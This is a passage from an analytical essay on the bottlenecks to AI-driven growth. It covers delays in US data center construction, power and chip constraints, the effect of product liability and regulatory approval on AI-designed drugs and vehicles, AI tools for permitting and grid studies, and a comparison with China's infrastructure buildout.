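Wang finds that newer developers are late most often, and so do Knuhtsen and colleagues. Core Scientific, which hosts computers for the cloud company CoreWeave, planned to start delivering capacity in the first half of 2025 and later aimed for 250 MW by the end of the year. It blamed its delays on permits, weather, construction problems and changes to Nvidia's GB200 system. At the end of 2025, its campus in Denton, Texas, had about a sixth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI projected for June 2026.

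Large, established developers can also miss deadlines. QTS has announced nearly 5 GW of capacity since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open it by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media.

### What had opened by late 2026

The easiest forecast to test is from Goldman Sachs, which in May expected the United States to add 13.6 GW of data center capacity in 2026. That figure already allows for delays (Goldman Sachs, *US Data Center Power Demand Likely to Surge*, 2026).

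In a late November note, the bank reported that American data center capacity and demand had grown by nearly 30% since January, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The May figures imply that capacity was about 45 GW at the start of the year, so roughly 13 GW had opened by then. A Chinese summary of the note, 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026), describes the 30% as growth in demand over the previous year, which Goldman had forecast in May at 32%. On either reading, growth in 2026 was close to what the bank expected.

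The full year may turn out better. 中财网 reports that Goldman now expects 18 GW for 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Goldman's May forecast implied that about 19 GW was due in the last nine months of 2026, and Goldman expected 60% of that to arrive. A total of 18 GW for the year would raise that share to about 80%. I am wary of the 80% figure because it requires another 5 GW in five weeks, and because some of the 18 GW may come from projects that were not on the schedule in May.

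SynMax's estimate of around 10 GW for 2026 now looks too low, since it would have made 2026 a slower year than 2025. Sightline's forecast is harder to judge, because it can only be tested by checking the 140 projects Sightline tracked. But even in its worst case, about 8 GW would open, a third more than Sightline counted in 2025. Half of the announced projects could therefore be late even in a record year for construction.

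Evidence from individual sites is mixed. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. In early April, satellite images showed six cleared plots, with building work on only one. Tom's Hardware reported that SynMax thought one building might open by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Oracle replied that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule. In June, Epoch AI projected that the first computers would start running at the beginning of January 2027, which supports SynMax's estimate but would miss the 2026 target only slightly.

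Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, as noted earlier, also reached a gigawatt a few months later than forecast.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every 10 months and its computing capacity every 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Over a year, power grows 2.3-fold and computing 3.3-fold. Each gigawatt therefore supports about 43% more computing than the year before, mainly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

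Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The capacity of the largest data center rose from about 100,000 at xAI's first Memphis site in September 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million in July, and it was still the largest site in November.

In June, Epoch AI projected that the next record would come in October 2027, when Google's Goodnight campus would reach 2 million. Just before then, the existing record would be less than a third of what the seven-month trend implies. If a campus in Cedar Rapids opens on time in November 2027, it would bring the record back to more than three quarters of the trend.

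These records are a poor measure of how late the average project is. The first site to reach a given size sets the record, so the trend can continue while most other sites run late. The whole industry is also growing more slowly than its largest site. Goldman Sachs expects total American capacity, including ordinary data centers, to reach 95 GW at the end of 2027, which would be a doubling in about 22 months.

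### What slippage does to growth

Suppose developers plan to double AI capacity every 10 months, as the largest site's power has done. If every project opens D months late, the capacity available on any date is what the plan called for D months earlier:

share of planned capacity = 2^(−D/10).

If every data center opens 3 months late, capacity at any given time is 81% of what was planned. A 6-month delay lowers it to 66%, and a 12-month delay to 44%. Capacity still doubles every 10 months, because the delay is the same for every data center.

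The delay equation gave a worse result because each factory's output paid for the next one. Here the plan is fixed in advance, which is roughly realistic while the largest companies pay for data centers with income from their other businesses and borrowed money. If AI revenue becomes the main source of funding, late openings will reduce the money available for the next round, and even a constant delay will slow growth.

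A delay that keeps getting longer slows growth in either case. If it lengthens by 3 months each year, 12 months of work completes only 9 months of the plan. The doubling time rises from 10 months to 10 / 0.75 = 13.3 months, and annual growth falls from 130% to 87%. The table shows capacity as a multiple of what the plan called for at the start.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
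| On schedule | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.1 |
| Constant 6-month delay | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Delay lengthening by 3 months a year | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The evidence up to late 2026 fits a roughly constant delay better than a lengthening one. The largest site's power was still on its 10-month trend in September, and SynMax found that construction had become faster once crews broke ground. Sightline and Goldman Sachs both expected punctuality to get worse in 2026. Goldman found that 72% of data centers due within a year had historically opened on time, and it forecast that 60% of capacity would do so. But the bank's later figures suggest that its forecast was, if anything, too pessimistic.

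There are more signs of lengthening in the plans for 2027 and beyond:

- In December 2025, Oracle moved several OpenAI data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026).
- Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Meta's Hyperion would be running at the start of 2028. Its newer projection is the end of that year.
- Morgan Stanley expects about 5 GW of American capacity to slip from 2028 to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).
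- Developers have not started building about half of the capacity due in 2028, as 中财网 reports.

Morgan Stanley's estimate implies a small average delay. Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW to open in 2028, so if 5 GW slipped by a year, the average delay would grow by little more than a month, well short of the 3 months a year in the example. The projects that haven't started construction are a bigger risk. Goldman says a data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, so one that starts in January 2027 would open between July 2028 and January 2029. Goldman thinks heavy spending could cut this to a year, but faster construction would help little if the project also has to wait for a power plant.

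### Power, chips or money?

Idle buildings and sites can help identify the binding constraint. If power is the limit, finished buildings sit without electricity. If chips are the limit, buildings with power sit without computers. If money is the limit, developers can't find lenders for good sites that have permits and power.

The clearest examples of delay are Hyperion and Project Jupiter, which both have finished buildings waiting for electricity. Jason Tofsky, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at Goldman Sachs, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck" (Mills, 2026).

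Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centers could be 32 GW short of power in 2028, or 34% of what developers say they will need, even after counting possible supply from gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants, EconoTimes reports. Like the estimates of delay, this figure depends on which planned projects are counted. If a third of them never open, or open late for other reasons, much of the gap disappears. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) cites an estimate that developers will build only about 35% of announced American capacity, but does not name its source.

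Goldman Sachs most often blames delays on shortages of equipment and labor, not power. According to Mills, the bank also counted 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. A single project can have several of these problems at once.

The evidence on chips is weaker. Only 1.4% of data center space in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Companies would have less reason to lease nearly all the available space if they couldn't get chips to put in it, which suggests that buildings with power are scarcer than chips. This isn't proof, because a company can lease space long before its chips arrive. Better chips also ease the power shortage, since each gigawatt supports more computing every year.

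Money for the buildout is becoming tighter. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs expects debt to pay for about 35% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, Mills reports.

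Disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs ended talks between OpenAI and Oracle about enlarging the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, according to Powerstack (2026), Sightline's newsletter. This left the developer, Crusoe, without a tenant for the expansion. Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion at Abilene, with the first computers due in September 2027. If this is the same project, the end of the talks didn't reduce total US capacity.

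Lenders and investors still seem willing to fund the strongest companies' plans. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier AI computing. Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast of the largest cloud companies' 2027 capital spending from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, according to the Chinese journalist 赵 in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本*. For these companies, power is the most likely limit on new sites in the United States, while a smaller developer may run out of money first.

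That order could change within a few years. If spending doubled every 10 months from 1.4% of GDP, it would pass 11% after two and a half years, in the second half of 2028. Few investors would pay for that without an enormous rise in AI revenue, however much power was available.

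## How do liability and product approval slow AI-designed products?

More computing power will let AI systems design more drugs, implants, vehicles and buildings. Before anyone can use them, a regulator may have to approve the design, and the companies that make, insure or sign off on it have to accept the risk that it hurts someone. Product liability, the law on who pays when a product causes harm, usually applies only after an injury, unlike lawsuits that try to stop data center construction. But the fear of having to pay can still keep a product off the market for years.

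### Who pays when an AI-made design fails

Suppose an AI system designs a steel bracket, a factory makes it, a licensed engineer approves it for a roof, and the roof collapses. Under negligence, injured people have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, for example that the engineer never checked the loads. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, not that anyone was careless.

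Strict liability is simplest to apply when the factory made the bracket badly. If the design is at fault, most American courts ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. AI may make it easier to prove that one was, because lawyers for the injured could use similar software to generate hundreds of alternative brackets in search of a safer one at the same price.

| Who they could sue | Usual rule | Main difficulty |
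|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the bracket | Strict liability | Proving that the design was defective |
| Engineer who signed the drawings | Negligence | Showing that a competent engineer would have noticed the fault |
| Developer of the AI system | Depends on the court | American courts disagree on when software counts as a product |

AI developers typically use their contracts to limit how much a customer can claim from them. The limit doesn't bind injured people, who never signed the contract, but it may prevent the manufacturer or engineer from recovering what they had to pay in compensation. Manufacturers and engineers can therefore bear much of the risk, even though they have little idea how the AI arrived at its design.

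### How insurance and professional sign-off slow adoption

Insurers base their prices largely on past claims, and a new kind of design has none. Suppose the AI-designed bracket would save a company $50,000 a year, and a failure would cost $10 million. The bracket is worth using if the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the expected annual loss $10,000, but not if the chance is 1 in 50, which makes it $200,000. An insurer who can't tell which figure is right may charge for the worse one or refuse cover, and the company will keep its old bracket even if the new one is safer.

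Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Professional sign-off limits speed more directly. A licensed engineer generally has to sign the structural drawings for a large American building and take responsibility for them. Suppose a design takes 40 hours and checking it takes another 10. If AI makes the design almost instant, only the checking limits output, and the engineer can finish five times as many projects. But an engineer who did not work through the design may need 20 hours to check it, which would reduce the gain to 2.5 times.

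Clear liability can also speed up adoption. A hospital that knows the manufacturer will pay for a faulty implant doesn't have to judge the engineering itself. An insurer can quote a price sooner when it knows whose mistakes it is covering, and a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to find faults before the sale. When liability is unclear, buyers and insurers get much less of this reassurance, and companies are still cautious.

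### When patients sued the suppliers of medical implants

Medical implants provide some of the strongest evidence that liability can hold back new products. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Vitek's implants had been breaking apart inside patients. With Vitek bankrupt, patients filed 651 lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant.

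DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required implant makers to cover any legal losses and to prove in advance that they had enough insurance.

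Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the results would not just reflect the failure of those products. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests the loss of materials was responsible, since a loss of interest in implants should have affected both groups. Congress shielded material suppliers from most of these claims in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

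Like DuPont, an AI developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of industries, can't supervise every use, and has far more money than a start-up that goes bankrupt after an accident. If lawsuits made one field too expensive, the developer could forbid customers to use its system there. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen.

But the comparison has limits. The plastic suppliers earned a negligible share of their revenue from implants, so they lost almost nothing by leaving, while AI companies probably hope to earn a great deal from medicine and engineering. Implant makers also often had no other source for a material, whereas a designer who loses access to one AI model can usually switch to another, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer withdraw.

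*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of 45 large medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, found a narrower effect. Companies facing mass lawsuits introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category while the cases continued, typically for about seven years. Their patenting and their launches in other categories did not fall. Launches in the affected category recovered soon after the cases ended, and the new products caused fewer and less severe injuries and malfunctions than the earlier ones.

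A company with a faulty product might have launched fewer new ones even without being sued, so the 40% may not all be due to the lawsuits. But even a temporary slowdown of seven years would be long for AI, since several generations of models could appear in that time.

### Light aircraft before and after 1994

American manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993, according to AIN (2024), an aviation news outlet. Many people in the industry blamed product liability, because manufacturers could face lawsuits over any plane they had ever built, including ones more than 40 years old.

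In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against the manufacturers of small planes more than 18 years old. The pilots' association AOPA reported a forecast that the number of planes that manufacturers could face claims over would fall from nearly 95,000 to 26,000 within six years. Five years after the act passed, annual shipments of piston aircraft had risen from just under 500 to more than 1,500, according to industry figures reported by Warwick of FlightGlobal.

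Production tripled, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the increase the act caused, and the American economy was booming at the time. Shipments were also still less than a tenth of the 1979 total, which included turbine aircraft. Either old claims caused only part of the collapse, or an industry can't recover quickly after losing its customers and skilled workers. The magazine Aviation Consumer notes that even the manufacturers' association considered its estimate of the jobs created uncertain.

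The act also changed how people flew. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the 18-year limit to test whether owners take more care when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. According to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), a later version of the study found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because owners flew somewhat less and changed the kind of flying they did.

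The aircraft case is most relevant to AI developers' liability for old designs. A developer whose system designs a million machine parts this year could face claims over them for decades, long after it has replaced the system. A time limit on claims would reduce that risk. The accident study suggests that shifting liability from AI developers to engineers and hospitals might lead them to check AI designs more carefully, but also to use them less.

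### When liability encourages research

Liability can also lead companies to do more research, since safer products mean fewer claims. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared the liability costs and research spending of large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. Very high liability costs reduced innovation.

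The comparison covers different companies at one time, so it can't firmly establish cause. Companies that develop unfamiliar products may both do more research and face more lawsuits. Still, the pattern fits the implant case, in which DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from the product. There have been so few claims over AI-designed products that nobody yet knows whether liability costs will be moderate enough to encourage safer designs or high enough to drive companies away.

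### AI liability law in the United States and the EU

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. Courts mostly apply each state's ordinary rules on negligence and product liability. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Of two Senate bills introduced in 2025, one would expand AI developers' liability and the other would limit it. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses their system, as long as the developers publish details of how it works and where it fails. This protection could keep developers in risky fields, as the 1998 law was meant to do for plastic suppliers, but it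 would give engineers even more reason to hesitate before signing off on a design. Both bills will expire if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

Federal law shields websites from liability for what their users post. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Congress is very unlikely to create an equivalent shield for generative AI, according to Pethokoukis in *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*.

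The EU has gone further toward making developers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts as products both software, including AI, and the digital files that tell a machine how to make a part. People who suffer injury or property damage don't have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

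The directive doesn't cover an engineer's advice, which is a service, so national negligence rules still apply to the person who signs the drawings. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Galasso and Luo note that many businesses opposed the product liability directive because they expected it to hurt innovation. It is too early to check whether it will, since the new rules have not yet applied to any product. The directive does at least settle whether software is a product, which should help insurers set prices.

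### Product approval is a separate delay

Liability and product approval are separate constraints, since a company can face liability for a product that needed no approval. Approval can take years even for a product that never hurts anyone, and in the United States the wait depends heavily on the type of product.

| Product | Who must agree before sale or use | What usually takes the time |
|---|---|---|
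| New drug | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Trials in patients |
| High-risk implant | FDA | Laboratory tests and often trials in patients |
| Car with ordinary controls | Nobody, because the manufacturer certifies it | The manufacturer's own tests |
| Car that doesn't meet federal standards | Federal road safety agency | Proving that it is at least as safe |
| Large building | Local officials and a licensed engineer | Checking the plans and inspecting the work |
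| Factory robot | No federal agency | The manufacturer's and buyer's own tests |

New materials can face several of these hurdles, since a new alloy may need one set of tests for a hip implant and another for a bridge. Some tests are slow by nature. Engineers can quickly freeze and thaw concrete samples in a laboratory to test whether the concrete would survive 20 winters, but they can't be sure that this reproduces everything that happens outdoors.

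Robots that build factories (last row) would raise the growth rate far more than a new drug would, and in the United States they are subject to liability but don't need federal approval.

Approval can also reduce liability, so a longer wait before the sale can mean less risk for the manufacturer afterward. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that pass the FDA's strictest review are largely protected from product liability lawsuits under state law. Lawsuits over such devices then declined, and Galasso and Luo found that this prevented the usual drop in new products. Viscusi argues in *Product and Occupational Liability* (1991) that regulators are better than courts at judging whether a design is defective.

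### Rentosertib: 18 months to design, nine more years to approve

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, on September 9, 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

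*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) provides the table's dates from the company's chief executive and its planned schedule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) provides the design time, and *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the company's researchers, provides the Phase 2a dates. The first two lengths in the table are approximate.

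| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the target and design the drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 |
| Finish laboratory tests and test safety in healthy people | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 |
| Phase 2a trial in 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Analyze the results and prepare Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Enroll 320 patients in Phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
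| Finish treating the last patients and get first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Apply for approval and wait for a decision | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

The whole process takes 129 months, or almost 11 years. AI clearly shortened the first step, which typically takes 2.5 to 4 years according to Insilico Medicine (2026). This saved 12 to 30 months, making the whole process 9% to 19% shorter than it would have been without AI. The chief executive said that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic," and even instant design would save only another 18 months.

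The regulator's review accounts for at most nine of the 129 months. The trials take much longer, and so does the 25-month gap before Phase 3, when the company presumably also had to raise money and agree on a trial design. Enrolling patients is the longest step. The schedule implies that each of about 50 hospitals will find one suitable patient every four months. More hospitals could shorten enrollment, but each patient would still take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, because the trial has to show whether the drug protects the lungs for that long.

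Even without a regulator, doctors would have good reason to want the trial. In Phase 2a, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. These averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 11 to a gain of 186 for the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo. A lung specialist quoted in *AI Meets IPF* said that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade.

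Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so if rentosertib works, many people diagnosed today will die before they can get it.

AI can increase the number of drugs in testing, even if each one takes as long as before. Insilico Medicine reports 31 drug candidates, of which 13 have permission for human trials and one has reached Phase 3. If many companies do the same, they will compete for the same patients and hospitals, which could slow enrollment.

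### Zoox and the rules for cars with drivers

Driverless cars face a different problem, because much of the law assumes a person is driving. Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox self-certified the vehicle's safety in 2022 and later received a federal exemption for research and demonstrations, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. It needed a broader exemption to charge for rides.

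In September 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced Zoox's application in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. It asked for public comments in March 2026 and granted the exemption in July, about ten months after the announcement. The exemption covers parts of eight safety standards, including those for mirrors, brakes and windshield wipers, and lasts until July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA (2026).

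Zoox may add up to 2,500 vehicles a year. That cap is loose for now, because the company had only 105 robotaxis in July, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. Shortly before the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke.

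Ten months is short compared with a drug trial, partly because Zoox had already been carrying passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco during testing. Most of the wait since 2022 came before NHTSA announced this application. Companies that add self-driving equipment to ordinary cars avoid this delay because their vehicles still have the controls that federal standards require.

NHTSA is rewriting several of those standards, and says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. It expects to have the first federal safety standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. Until then, other companies with vehicles like Zoox's will need their own exemptions. Tesla has started producing its Cybercab, which also lacks human controls, but as of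 July had not explained how it would get approval.

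## Can the delays be shortened or avoided?

How much a delay can be shortened depends on what people are waiting for. A regulator can drop a rule that requires cars to have a steering wheel, but a clinical trial that needs to observe patients for a year can't be finished sooner.

| What would shorten the wait | Examples | What AI can do about it now |
|---|---|---|
| Faster analysis | Grid studies, drafting an impact statement, sorting public comments | A lot, since the work is mostly reading, writing and calculation |
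| More workers, machines or factories | Transformers, gas turbines, electricians | Little, until robots can do the work |
| A decision or a new law | A rezoning, a pipeline across state land, a moratorium | Better applications, but not the decision itself |
| Only the passage of time | A year of treatment in a drug trial, a season of wildlife surveys, hardening concrete | Occasionally, a way to need less time |

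Even the delays in the last row are not completely fixed. If researchers found an early sign in the blood that reliably predicted lung damage, and regulators accepted it, a trial like rentosertib's could be shorter than 52 weeks. Builders traditionally judge the strength of concrete after 28 days, but some mixes harden sooner, and AI can help find them.

### AI tools for permits

*PermitAI*, a presentation by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), gives test results for AI tools for NEPA reviews. In more than ten real cases, one tool cut the time needed to sort public comments by an average of 94%. It handled over 2,500 comments an hour, so the 22,500 comments on Project Jupiter's fuel cells would have taken it about nine hours. AI tools also made research in old review documents around 50% more efficient. The smallest gain was in drafting, where 19 experts estimated that AI agents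 could save up to about 15% of the time needed to write a section of an impact statement. The drafts still need human oversight, according to a researcher quoted by PNNL (2026).

The laboratory is looking for commercial partners and funding, so it has a reason to present good numbers. The numbers also measure single tasks, not whole reviews. Suppose a 24-month review includes 3 months of sorting comments, 4 months of research and 8 months of drafting, with no overlap. If "50% more efficient" means half the time, the tools would save about 6 months. The other 9 months, for things like field surveys and talks between agencies, would not change.

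England is still piloting AI tools for planning. In June 2026 the housing ministry presented a prototype that should help planning officers process applications faster (MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026)). The ministry has also tested AI on responses to local plans, which can take officials weeks to read and sort before they start analysing them (MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026)). Neither project is yet evidence that anyone gets a decision sooner.

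### AI tools for grid studies

The results for grid studies are stronger. *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation cut the time that SPP, the grid operator for the central states, needs to build the computer models a study starts from, from 12 weeks to two. In the Midwest, MISO delivered the first phase of a group study in about 90 days, when earlier ones had taken more than two years. Part of that improvement may be because the group was smaller, with 351 requests, fewer than half as many as the one before.

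Developers have to decide after this first phase whether to continue, and they complain that the automated estimates of their upgrade costs are less certain than those from other tools. If engineers have to correct the estimates later, some of the time saved will be lost. MISO wants to finish all three phases within a year, but its recent cycles have taken three to four years, and in the first half of 2026 it kept postponing the end dates despite the automation.

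Campbell and colleagues found no strong evidence so far that plants get connected sooner. Part of the reason is that SPP's ten weeks are about 4% of the 58 months the typical plant opening in early 2026 had waited. MISO attributed about 40% of the delays after the studies to the companies that own transmission lines, 18% to regulation and 8% to supply chains.

Similarly, PJM uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check applications, but is still evaluating what difference it makes, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026). Power plants totaling 51 GW have signed agreements, but many are waiting for state permits or equipment, or are not being built at all. A manager at the developer EDP Renewables says in Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* that utilities want several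 years to build even simple upgrades.

### When AI writes the objections

Opponents of a project can use AI too. The journalist Peters points out that a resident can now have AI scan every planning notice within three miles and object to all of them. One AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. At five minutes each, an officer would need more than three working weeks to read them. A housing application in the Midlands drew more than 500 objection emails, according to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*.

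Paid services promise objections based on planning policy within minutes, but Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) reports that some AI-written objections cite court cases that don't exist. Council staff have to look for each of those cases before ignoring it. The Planning Advisory Service, which helps English councils, has responded with guidelines written partly for AI systems (PAS's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*).

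Councils can also use AI to read objections. At the speed PNNL reports, its tool would sort the Manchester objections in under 40 minutes. According to RICS, the surveyors' professional body, the Financial Times presented a planned English trial of a Google-built planning tool partly as a defense against large numbers of objections.

The number of objections probably matters less than their quality, since repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger. But AI could help a small group with no lawyer find a real mistake, like the early advertisement that led developers in Prince William County to lose their zoning. Developers and counties could also use AI to check for such mistakes before the vote, which would leave fewer to find. In the meantime, I expect more lawsuits, because complaints are getting easier to write while the number of judges stays about the same. Nobody seems to have measured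 the net effect, and most of the evidence on objections comes from a few English cases.

### Robots and prefabrication

Robots could reduce the need for scarce workers, but so far they mostly do one repetitive task each. The power company AES says its robot, which lifts solar panels into place, halves the installation time. If placing panels takes 4 of the 12 months needed to build a solar farm, the robot would save 2 months of the nearly five years between requesting a grid connection and opening. Installing the cables, pipes and equipment inside a data center is much harder for a robot because they differ from room to room.

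Prefabrication moves work into a factory, where it can start before the site has a permit. The Chinese company Broad put up a 57-story tower in Changsha in 19 working days, but it had spent four and a half months making the modules, and it built the first 20 floors the year before the rest. At Vineland, Nebius put up the building's shell quickly with precast walls, then waited a long time for chillers.

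A factory that makes buildings also needs steady orders. Katerra, an American company that wanted to make apartment buildings this way, raised about $2 billion and went bankrupt in 2021. Large data centers suit the method better because their halls are nearly identical, but prefabricating a power room doesn't remove the need for a transformer.

### Does China avoid the problem?

If approvals and grid connections are slow in the United States, a company or a rival country could build elsewhere. Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

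Capacity figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a solar panel produces nothing at night. The table shows the average output of plants that opened in 2024, assuming that Chinese solar produces 14% of its maximum over a year, wind 24%, coal and gas 50%, hydro 38% and nuclear 90%. American solar and wind farms produce a larger share of their maximum, about 24% and 34%.

| Opened in 2024 | China, capacity | China, average output | US, capacity | US, average output |
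|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 GW | 39 GW | 30 GW | 7 GW |
| Wind | 80 GW | 19 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW |
| Coal and gas | 54 GW | 27 GW | 2 GW | 1 GW |
| Hydro and nuclear | 18 GW | 9 GW | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | 429 GW | 94 GW | 38 GW | 11 GW |

After the conversion, China's lead is still between 8 and 9 times, down from about 11. (The US column excludes rooftop solar, which would add roughly 1 GW of average output, and about 10 GW of batteries, which don't generate power.) But not all of the Chinese power is available for AI. China's electricity use grew by about 630,000 GWh that year, or 72 GW on average, so most of the new output already had customers.

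Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that this expansion could help China narrow the AI gap. Building is also cheaper there. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a 400 MW data center costs about $2.4 billion in China, excluding computers, compared with $4 billion in the United States. Yet Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that China has only a little over 24 GW of data centers, while the United States will have 56 GW at the end of 2026.

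Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its computing capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

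More electricity would not close Horinger's gap with Colossus 2. With its present chips, Horinger gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt, so a full gigawatt would give it about 480,000, less than half of what Colossus 2 has. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

Huawei didn't build especially fast either. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), crews began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later, which is within the American range. The campus had 170 MW of IT power after 34 months, while New Carlisle in Indiana had more than five times that after 25 months. Perhaps Huawei saw no reason to hurry with buildings it couldn't fill.

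The limit at Horinger is therefore chips, largely because of American export controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

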